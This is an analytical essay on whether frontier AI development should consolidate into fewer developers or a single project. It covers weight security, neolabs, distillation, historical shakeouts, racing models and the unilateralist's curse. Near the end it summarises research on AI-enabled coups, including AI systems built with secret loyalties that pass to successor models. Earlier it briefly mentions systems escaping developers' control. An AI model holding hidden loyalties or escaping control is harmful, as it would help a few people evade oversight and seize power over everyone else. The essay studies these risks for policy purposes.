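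Aschenbrenner thought security alone justified a government project. If China could copy a superintelligent model's weights, an American lead would be worth nothing, and he doubted that any private company could resist a determined Chinese effort to steal them. Protecting the weights would require constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, and guarded data centres, and he thought only the government could provide these.

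A single project could also slow down without losing customers to a competitor. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months. The managers of a single project could decide on such a delay themselves, whereas separate companies would have to agree on it, and antitrust law makes that kind of agreement risky.

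Aschenbrenner also wanted one accountable chain of command. He argued that a private laboratory with superintelligence would put military power in the hands of a chief executive or a nonprofit board, and that OpenAI's crisis of 2023 showed how quickly a laboratory's special governance rules can collapse. Governments already control nuclear weapons through laws, courts and officers who can refuse illegal orders. He was not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thought the private alternative was worse.

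### Forethought's doubts

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts part of each argument but concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good. It calls this a best guess and warns against being sure that centralising would be good.

The paper agrees that companies would have less reason to race if they had no western competitor. But regulation could also reduce that pressure, and competition has some safety benefits, because companies check each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might lengthen the lead over China, while bureaucracy and the loss of different approaches might shorten it. China might also respond by centralising its own developers or trying harder to steal model weights.

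A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on securing them. It would also attract more serious and earlier attacks. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would have more employees and buildings to protect.

Forethought objects that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no competitor able to expose its mistakes or offer customers an alternative. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so other people would have weaker AI to defend their interests. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because it would not have to share the president's attention with rival projects. Good rules could limit these effects, but a powerful project might later ignore them. A company that needs to sell its models to survive could not stop selling them so easily.

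Forethought also rejects the claim that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their training costs. The earlier calculation from Sutton's formula also suggests more than one frontier developer, about three to seven. A government that wants to be closely involved can use contracts, as the Pentagon did with several developers.

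### Which premises carry the conclusion

Forethought's argument is weaker if China cannot respond to an American merger. Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough test. The five leading American developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used at least 10 percent, so pooling everything would give the merged project at most about five times OpenAI's capacity. If doubling performance takes a hundredfold increase in compute, the best model would improve by

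5^(1/6.6) ≈ 1.28

or about 28 percent. Suppose the largest Chinese developer has a fifth of the compute that its country's developers use. If China merged them all, its best model would improve by the same 28 percent and the relative gap would not change. China's small share of the world's chips therefore does not stop it from matching the gain. A merger would lengthen the American lead only if China could not organise one, or if combining research teams helped the United States more than it helped China.

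Critics of Forethought's essay think it leaves out the danger of having several developers try at all. Each might build a system that escapes control. If four developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of a catastrophic failure, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent

If four developers each had a 10 percent chance of failure, and those failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 34 percent. A single project would be safer as long as its own chance of failure stayed below that, which strongly favours centralising. But if all four used the same methods and would fail for the same reason, the total chance would stay close to 10 percent, and a merger would remove the outsiders most likely to spot the fault.

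The security argument for a single project depends on how many projects the government can protect. If it could protect only one, and theft would wipe out the lead, even someone who shared Forethought's fear of concentrated power would have to accept Aschenbrenner's conclusion. Forethought's researchers see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several, but say they are not security experts. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance is some evidence for their view, since the government vetted a private company without owning it. But clearance for ordinary classified work involves far less protection than Aschenbrenner has in mind, and critics add that each extra project employs more people who could leak secrets.

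Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available evidence on how a merger would affect power. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had other customers, and it could sue because it was separate from the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Lin found that the government's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how Claude works, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up if anyone had asked. In a single project, the officials who misunderstood the technology could also be in charge of it, and their engineers would have no separate company from which to object.

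But the government still obtained AI for the military from OpenAI within hours of dropping Anthropic. The presence of several developers did more to protect one company's right to refuse than to limit what the state could do. Aschenbrenner could add that courts did restrain the government, as he expected such institutions to do. But the courts were slow and divided. The California court took a month to suspend the measures and six months to rule, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war.

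Forethought suggests designs that would keep some benefits of both arrangements. A central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share nearly its best models with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. A third idea is to make the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the rate of return on compute assumed above, those models would be about 70 percent as good as the leader's:

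0.1^(1/6.6) ≈ 0.71

Competitors would start each generation well behind the leader but would not have to rebuild everything themselves. The leader would have less reason to invest, because part of each advance would soon go to its rivals. Every sale of weights would also create another copy that spies could steal.

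## How developers enter, split off and fail

A single national project would have to keep its researchers, which frontier developers have often failed to do. Anthropic began in 2021, when a group led by Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI after disagreeing about its direction. Five years later it was earning more than OpenAI. Departures like this add developers, as do published models, which give newcomers a starting point, and techniques for training a model on a competitor's answers. But developers also run out of money, and some older industries with many competitors lost most of them within a few decades.

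### Researchers who leave

The economist Steven Klepper theorized that disagreements like the one at OpenAI lead to new companies. In *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (2007), employees who cannot persuade their employer to pursue an idea leave and pursue it as competitors. Ilya Sutskever followed a similar path when he co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

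Investors call such companies neolabs. The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35 percent had a commercial product. Radical Ventures, which co-led one neolab's latest funding round, counts more than 40 founded over three years, which have raised $40 billion. The larger total is about half of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing.

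The table lists six of the best-known new laboratories. The figures come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, an analysis by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, except for Discovery Loop's funding, which its chief executive announced on 2 December (Dean, 2026, *Our Seed Round*). The last column gives FutureSearch's median forecast for when each laboratory will have a frontier model, meaning one in the top five of a recognised index or, if unreleased, one that experts judge to be that good.

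| Laboratory | Founder and former employer | Money raised | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | First frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | about $8 billion | None | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, Google DeepMind | about $4.6 billion | 30, for Beam 1.0 | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, OpenAI | over $2 billion | 41 at launch, about 25 on the revised index, for Inkling | January 2032 |
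| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | None | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Google | $1.2 billion | None | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | about $1 billion | None | June 2039 |

When Reflection released Beam 1.0 in October 2026, the fifth-best model on the index scored 54. The missing scores are partly deliberate. Safe Superintelligence, which has about 50 staff, does not plan to release anything until it has built a safe superintelligence. LeCun thinks language models cannot reach human-level AI, so a ranking of language models would not measure his laboratory's progress.

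FutureSearch concludes that investors in these companies are betting that AI will not rapidly improve itself. If OpenAI or Anthropic automated its own research within a few years, a laboratory founded in 2025 would have no time to catch up. But FutureSearch helped write the timelines behind *AI 2027*, so it starts from the view that AI will accelerate. Its ranges are also very wide, with the one for Safe Superintelligence running from November 2027 to July 2039. A similar forecast in 2021 would probably have given Anthropic little chance, since its first funding round brought in only $124 million, although competing required far less money then.

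### Suppliers that back the challengers

The companies that supply the leading developers also invest in new ones. The Decoder reported that Google and Nvidia have invested in Safe Superintelligence and that Google provides it with chips. Nvidia invested another $5 billion in July 2026 and gave the laboratory early access to its next generation of chips. Google has also invested in Ineffable, alongside a British government fund. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has invested in Discovery Loop, which four Google researchers left to found.

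A supplier with two or three enormous customers has a weak bargaining position, and every new laboratory is another potential buyer. A small stake in a laboratory also costs little compared with what it could return. When Anthropic listed, Amazon's shares in it were worth about nine times what Amazon had invested, which would cover the losses on many failed investments.

The new developers increase the number of AI developers but are not very independent. Reflection rents computing capacity from SpaceX, a competing developer, for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. At that price, all the money Reflection has raised would pay the rent for about two and a half years, with nothing left for staff. Unlike OpenAI, Reflection is too small to make suppliers compete for its business.

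### Starting from a published model

A newcomer that starts from an open-weight model can skip the most expensive step, the first training run, which the original developer has already paid for. The newcomer downloads the parameters, continues training on its own data or on practice problems, and sells the result. Thinking Machines sells a tool called Tinker that customers use to adapt existing models.

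This route leads more easily to the second rank of developers than to the first. The newcomer starts several months behind the frontier and, like Naver in South Korea's contest, depends on someone else for the next generation. It can catch up on a particular task, such as reading medical scans, but needs its own large training run to pass the leaders in general ability.

If a developer failed, others could still run its published model weights on their own chips, although the models would slowly become outdated. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, suggests that open-weight models could become the "stranded assets" that support later innovation if the AI boom collapses, provided regulation allows it.

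### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in 2015. Vinyals and Dean are among the founders of Discovery Loop, and Hinton is an investor.

A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token. In ordinary training, the developer compares these probabilities with the single token that came next in a real text. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's whole set of probabilities. If the teacher gives token i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training reduces

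loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is smallest when the two sets match. Suppose a text says "take the tablets with food". Ordinary training teaches the student that the next word was "food". A teacher that gives "food" 60 percent, "water" 35 percent and "petrol" almost nothing also shows it which other words would have made sense. An outsider using an API usually sees only the words the teacher chose, so it has to collect many answers to learn as much.

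In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that imitating a larger model was a simpler and more effective way to improve a small model than having it practise on problems by itself. DeepSeek tried both methods on the same open-weight model, which had 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47 percent of the questions in a difficult school mathematics competition after practising by itself, and 73 percent after learning from worked answers written by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model.

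DeepSeek was copying its own model, but competitors can do the same without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is Anthropic's account, and it has an interest in presenting Chinese competitors as copyists. The cost would have been small. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the price of Anthropic's top model in November 2026 gives

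16 million × 2,000 × $40 per million tokens ≈ $1.3 million

or about a quarter of the reported cost of training DeepSeek's V3.

Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but much less of its knowledge. A developer that imitates another model still needs a good model to start from, and imitation alone will not make its model better than the original.

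The leading developers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models. They look for groups of accounts that send suspiciously similar requests and ask some customers to prove their identity. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning since 2024, partly because the full reasoning would be valuable to imitators. None of these measures can stop copying completely, because a paying customer has to see the answers. Only keeping a model private is sure to prevent such copying, which gives a leading developer another reason to reserve its best model for its own research.

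### How 272 car makers became nine

Economists call a steep fall in the number of firms in a growing industry a shakeout. In the American car industry, the number fell from 272 in 1909 to nine in 1941, according to *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001), which traced every company that sold cars to the public from 1895 to 1966. After 1930, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made more than 80 percent of American cars.

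His explanation starts with research that lowers the cost of making each car. Leaving out the cost of growing and random bad luck, a company's profit in his model is

profit = (p − c + a·g(r))·q − r

where p is the price of a car, c is the basic cost of making one, r is spending on research, g(r) is the saving per car that the spending produces, a is how good the company is at research, and q is the number of cars it makes. The saving applies to every car, so the same discovery is worth more to a larger company. Suppose $1 million of research saves $5 a car. A company that makes a million cars gains $5 million. One that makes 50,000 gains $250,000, so it is better off not doing the research.

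Large companies therefore do more research, earn more on each car and grow faster. As they grow, the price falls towards their costs. Eventually no newcomer can enter at a profit, however talented, and the companies that arrived late or were poor at research begin to close. Among equally able companies, the earliest are always the largest. Klepper's model explains which companies survive, as well as how many a market can hold, which Sutton's model also gives.

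At age 15, car companies founded by 1904 were 76 percent less likely to close in a given year than those founded after 1909. Companies founded by former employees of successful car makers also did unusually well. Olds, Buick, Cadillac and Ford produced 22 such spin-offs, which in turn led to 19 more. Employees were also more likely to leave and start a spin-off around the time their company was bought, so acquisitions can create competitors as well as remove them.

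*Scaling Production*, a later study of the same industry, disputes how much the spin-offs mattered. It argues that Detroit was already leading by 1903, that some of Klepper's spin-offs may not have been spin-offs, and that he should have looked at how many cars each firm made as well as how long it lasted. These objections concern why the industry settled in Detroit and do not affect the finding that the number of firms fell from 272 to nine.

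The car industry's history and Klepper's model of it weaken the case for expecting AI developers to stay numerous. Entry peaked in 1907, when 82 new car companies were founded, only two years before the total number of companies began its long fall. A wave of new AI laboratories is therefore poor evidence that the field will stay open. Klepper's model assumes that competitors can copy every improvement for free one period later, yet the number of companies still falls, because the largest earn enough before then to pay for the next improvement. Distillation and open-weight models make copying cheaper and faster, but they do not remove the largest companies' head start.

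### Why laser makers stayed numerous

Laser makers avoided a shakeout for decades. In the United States, the number of producers grew for about 35 years. The number of German firms stabilized in the late 1990s, and the German industry still hadn't had a shakeout after 50 years, according to Buenstorf and Heinisch (2018), in *Science and industry evolution*.

Early lasers differed in wavelength and power, and each job needed its own type. A company that led in one type could not use its advantage in another, so the industry was divided into many small markets. In the late 1980s a more versatile design, the diode-pumped solid-state laser, began to replace several older types. The number of US laser producers fell from 172 in 1996 to 87 in 2007, a decline that Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper (2014), in *Latent submarket dynamics and industry evolution*, attribute to this merging of separate markets.

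A general-purpose AI model resembles the versatile laser more than the specialised ones because it serves many kinds of customer, which points towards a shakeout. But Germany had access to the same lasers and kept its producers. Buenstorf and Heinisch partly credit university researchers, whose startups became more competitive after Germany reformed how universities and companies work together. For university researchers to play a similar role in AI, universities would need far more computing capacity than they have now.

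### The argument from the railways

A shakeout can take thirty years, but a financial crash could concentrate an industry much faster. In February, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued that AI was consolidating around a few dominant firms. In November, he warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) that a bust like that of the railways could let those firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

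American railway companies laid track well ahead of demand, mostly with borrowed money. The industry went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and spending reached nearly 5 percent of GDP at its peak, Fortune (2026) reports. During the depression of the 1890s, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them and combined them into larger systems, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of the network. The AI boom may be bigger relative to GDP. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia University, estimates that American spending on data centres will average 3.63 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24 percent for the railways between 1870 and 1890, according to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*.

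Others had made the same argument about AI before Wheeler. In January, Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* predicted that a loss of confidence would force startups to sell at low prices, and that the largest companies would acquire their staff and technology. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the largest companies have enough money to survive short-term losses that others cannot.

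Investors were already nervous in late 2026. The economist Paul Krugman writes in *After the Bubble Bursts* that shares in the large cloud companies had fallen 27 percent from their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive. By 26 November, Anthropic's shares were trading below their listing price, according to the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily (*Off the Rails*, 2026).

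### What a halving of outside funding would do

How well the railway comparison fits depends on which developers have unavoidable bills and which have other profits to pay them with. The following stress test is not a forecast. It assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI spread their spending commitments evenly until the end of 2030, that their revenue stays at its latest rate, and that they had planned to cover the difference with outside money, which then falls by half.

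| A year, in billions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending commitments | $110 | $185 |
| Revenue at the latest rate | $68 | $50 |
| Outside money needed | $42 | $135 |
| Missing if half of it disappears | $21 | $68 |
| Growth in revenue that would replace it | 31 percent | 135 percent |

Both companies also have to pay their staff, so the gaps are probably larger. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, and the $107 billion it raised around its listing would cover its whole gap for about two and a half years. OpenAI would have to more than double its revenue to close its gap, and its revenue stalled in the autumn.

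Neither company could simply cut its spending. When Anthropic filed to go public, it disclosed $657 billion of infrastructure deals, of which it must pay $498 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* *Of Miracles and Moats*, from the business newsletter Not Boring, describes several possible futures for Anthropic. In one, competition slows its growth just enough that its commitments force it to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple. In another, it becomes the most valuable company in history.

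Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta plan to spend more than $760 billion on capital projects, Fat Tail Daily reports, but they earn most of their money from search, advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services, and they could postpone part of the spending. Their profits protect them only partly. Alphabet's spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $9.1 billion in one recent quarter, and Microsoft would lose about a tenth of its revenue if OpenAI failed.

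The large companies' stakes in developers would also lose value. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings, and Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains (Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*). Sharma warns that these holdings could spread one company's failure to the others. Losing these paper gains would reduce reported profits but would not use up cash, so Amazon and Alphabet could still afford acquisitions.

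They would also be well placed to buy. Amazon holds Anthropic's notes, and Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of them. Lenders are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, which is how bankers came to reorganise the railways. The founders' votes protect Anthropic from an unwanted takeover only as long as it can pay its debts. American merger rules may also let a company buy a competitor that it could not normally buy if the competitor is about to fail, has little chance of reorganising, and has no other buyer that would harm competition less. A crash would make all three conditions easier to show.

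SpaceX is harder to classify because it both develops AI and rents chips to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, SpaceX would lose income but could use the chips for Grok.

The new laboratories owe much less, so they would be less likely to go bankrupt. Reflection could give up its lease with 90 days' notice, and Safe Superintelligence has a large reserve and a small payroll. They would instead become unable to afford a frontier training run, and larger companies could more easily take their researchers through licence-and-hire deals.

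The history of the car industry suggests that most failing developers would not be absorbed. Only about 6 percent of American car makers left the industry through a merger or by selling to another car maker, and most of the others stopped making cars. A buyer of a failed AI developer would get chips and models that lose value within a few years, unlike the buyer of a failed railway, whose track would last for decades. The largest companies might therefore wait for a competitor to close, hire its best staff and win its customers without buying anything. Regulators would then have no deal to review, even though Wheeler's warning might seem to call for merger control.

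## What fewer developers would mean for power and safety

When an AI developer fails, its customers move to the remaining developers, which gain more power the fewer of them there are. The field could settle at a handful of developers tied to a few cloud providers, shrink to one dominant group in the United States and one in China, or end in a single project. Competition spreads power only if it keeps prices down, lets customers switch suppliers and stops any one company from cutting off their access.

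Sutton's simple case gives a rough guide to prices. If N equal developers sell the same product, the price is N/(N − 1) times the cost of an extra unit. Five developers would charge 25 percent more than that cost, and two would charge double that cost. With one developer the formula sets no limit, so the price would depend on how much customers would pay before they gave up the product or switched to an older open-weight model.

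### A handful of developers tied to a few cloud providers

As of December 2026, the field is close to this outcome. It could settle there without any merger, but only if the new laboratories fell short of the frontier and OpenAI and Anthropic kept renting most of their capacity from the same few suppliers.

If several developers remained, customers would keep most of their protection against losing a supplier, because a developer that withheld its model could not stop them from getting a similar one. When OpenAI threatened to stop supplying Cursor, programmers could still choose models from Anthropic and Google there. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI.

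The developers themselves have less protection because they rent from the same few suppliers. If those suppliers raised their prices, Google would gain customers for its own models, because it owns its data centres.

The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found that firms adopting non-generative AI had not gained significantly in market power, whereas concentration in AI innovation was associated with higher concentration of sales. These are correlations and not direct evidence about frontier models, but they suggest that AI use can spread widely while AI development becomes more concentrated.

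### One dominant group in each of the United States and China

In the United States, consolidation into a single AI developer would take a crash that put most developers out of business, a lead in automated research that competitors could not overcome, or a merger that the authorities accepted. In China, the government would probably have to combine at least nine companies with different private and municipal owners. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts the chance of an industry crash at 25 percent, up from 15 percent in its first version. This estimate is a judgement, and more than one developer could survive a crash.

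Two groups that competed everywhere would charge about double their costs under Sutton's formula. A bank in Brazil might be able to choose between them, but an American hospital or a Chinese ministry probably could not, because the American and Chinese governments would each keep the other country's models out of sensitive work. Each group would be close to a monopoly at home, where only open-weight models would limit its prices.

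Chinese companies publish many of those models today. If they merged, a single management would decide whether to keep publishing them. If it stopped, a six-month lag behind the frontier would grow by a month every month.

The Pentagon could not simply replace a dominant American group with another supplier, as it could in its dispute with Anthropic. That would give the group more bargaining power, but it would also give the Pentagon a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets Anthropic's exclusion as a sign that the government will not leave national security AI to companies' own usage policies. Competition would therefore still spread some power between the two countries, but very little within either of them.

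### A single project

This outcome would require a treaty covering both the United States and China, or a lead so large that other developers no longer mattered. A merger of all the American developers would not be enough, because China would still have its own.

A single remaining AI project could set any price, high or low. Many towns buy electricity from a single supplier without falling under its control, because a regulator sets the price and the state is stronger than the company. A regulator could protect the public from an AI project in this way only if it understood the project's systems well enough to check them and the project could not overpower the state.

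In that case competition would not spread power. Forethought notes that the first project to build AGI might give power back to others, for example by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but that this would be the project's own choice.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that fewer developers would be safer. It models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, capability matters much more than risk-taking.

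A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

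s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If this value is above 1, teams take complete precautions and there is no risk. When μ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 75 percent with four.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows their results for a fierce race (μ = 1, e = 1) and a milder one in which skill matters more (μ = 5) and enmity is lower (e = 0.5).

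| What teams know | Fierce race, two teams | Fierce race, four teams | Milder race, two teams | Milder race, four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 80% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 80% | 10% | 18% |

More teams usually make an AI race more dangerous. The exception is a milder race in which each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks there and a weak team is less likely to beat three rivals than one.

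Real developers are closest to the bottom row, since anyone can compare their released models. In that case the winner's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a close race is dangerous. This conflicts with the economic argument for competition, which is that close rivals protect customers.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. Reducing enmity between teams is an alternative. In their formula for uninformed teams, enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear only as a product, so halving the enmity among four teams reduces the risk as much as merging them into two. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that joint safety research could reduce enmity by giving each laboratory a stake in the others' standards, while they continue to compete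 over products.

Two of the model's assumptions favour merging. It assumes that complete precautions remove all risk, so a single team, which cannot lose, would take them and be perfectly safe. A real project could be careful and still make a mistake. The model also counts no harm from a winner that uses a working AI to dominate everyone else. A third assumption favours having more competitors, because losing teams in the model never cause a disaster, although in practice a developer in third place could. Finally, the model has one race with one winner, whereas the lead in AI has passed from one developer to another about a dozen times since early 2024.

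### Newer models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed total of industry resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The paper finds that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments", but so can limits on resources, binding commitments and the entry of a cautious public developer, which would add a competitor.

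Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race quantitatively. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing capacity to devote to making its AI more capable. Finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one laboratory wipes out them all, and each considers only its own share of the danger it adds.

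| Case | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three under a common speed rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes the 75 percent starting risk, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though for less specific circumstances. When he starts from 25 percent instead, a rule that binds all three laboratories reduces the risk to 3.8 percent. The differences between cases are more useful than the risk levels themselves. Starting from 75 percent, going from three laboratories to two removes 22 percentage points of risk, while a rule that binds all three removes 69. If only one of the three slows to the pace set by the rule, the risk falls to 57 percent,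 because the other two slow down only partly.

With one laboratory, Gan's condition for how fast to go is the same as under a common rule. A single project would therefore also reach about 6 percent, but only if its managers cared about its long-term value and nobody pressed them to hurry.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common pace if each published its discoveries immediately, since none could then get ahead. He treats this as an ideal case because real publication is delayed and reaches foreign competitors. But it shows that the incentive to race comes from the prize for being first, and a merger is only one way to remove that prize.

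Competitors may also restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the risk of disaster is low, they race forever. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research, because each knows that a disaster would end its profits. In between, either outcome is possible. Two dominant groups might therefore slow down without merging if both believed the danger was serious.

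Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because one firm can then build a lead before the other responds. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about competitors makes teams less careful. The results differ because that paper models a single race, where learning that a competitor is close gives a team reason to cut corners. In a continuing race, a firm gains less by speeding up because its competitors can see this and respond. AI development is more like the continuing race, since developers release models every few months.

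People in an experiment behaved partly as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants took their opponent's earlier choices into account and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. A game is weak evidence about company boards, but it suggests that the process of consolidation could itself be dangerous, because a shakeout produces several developers that are losing and short of money before it leaves a few secure ones.

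### The unilateralist's curse

More developers can also be dangerous without a race. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best, because the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

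Suppose five developers each consider publishing a model's weights, which would in fact do harm. Each misjudges the effect by a random amount, and the true harm equals one standard deviation of that error. Each developer then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58 percent

A single project making one judgement would publish 16 percent of the time, while five developers deciding by majority would publish about 3 percent of the time. Merging the developers helps less than requiring a majority to agree, because a merger replaces five judgements with one.

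If publishing the model would do equally large good, the single project would wrongly hold it back 16 percent of the time. Five separate developers would all hold it back in about one in 10,000 cases. Separate actors are therefore valuable when the risk is that nobody will act, such as when someone needs to reveal a fault that others would rather hide. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a broader objection, noting that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform.

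The unilateralist's curse applies most strongly to actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing model weights. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could pay for a frontier model, but a merger of the leading American companies would leave all the others free to act.

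### Seizures of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most detailed case against concentration. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse orders. AI that could replace them would remove this check.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A head of state or chief executive could openly make AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build in a secret loyalty, which AI systems could pass on to the next generation as they help develop it. A few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for planning or hacking. A coup does not need control of the whole army, since 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967.

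The number of developers matters most for the risks of secret loyalties in AI systems and exclusive access to advanced AI. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would have the expertise to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the army and government would depend on it for their AI. If several developers had similar abilities and one tried to seize power, its opponents would have comparable AI.

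Short leads may not preserve this balance. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone will produce about three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after AI fully automates its own research. In that case, a developer with a four-month lead would be ahead by roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If Erdil and Barnett are right about the limit on a self-improvement loop, such a jump would be much less likely.

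Davidson and colleagues write that executives or officials could still seize power even if several companies were at the frontier of AI. Each company has its own small group of leaders, and automation may reduce the number of employees who would notice a plot. Having more developers therefore means more people who could plot as well as more people who could stop them.

Supporters of a single project can answer, as Aschenbrenner does, that laws and courts already restrain how governments use dangerous weapons. Davidson and colleagues propose that, if a government creates such a project, the legislature and courts should oversee it and no official should be able to direct it alone. They still advise governments to avoid centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and they admit that a leader who is gaining power might remove many safeguards.

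The argument that consolidation could make a coup easier depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials. A single seller of today's models could overcharge customers and favour its friends, but it would still need people to carry out a coup.

### Shared failures

A single developer could also harm many people by accident. Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance in a given year of a fault that puts it out of use. If everyone relies on one model, there is a 1 percent chance that everyone loses service at once. If customers are split evenly among four models that fail independently, the chance that all four fail in the same year is one in 100 million.

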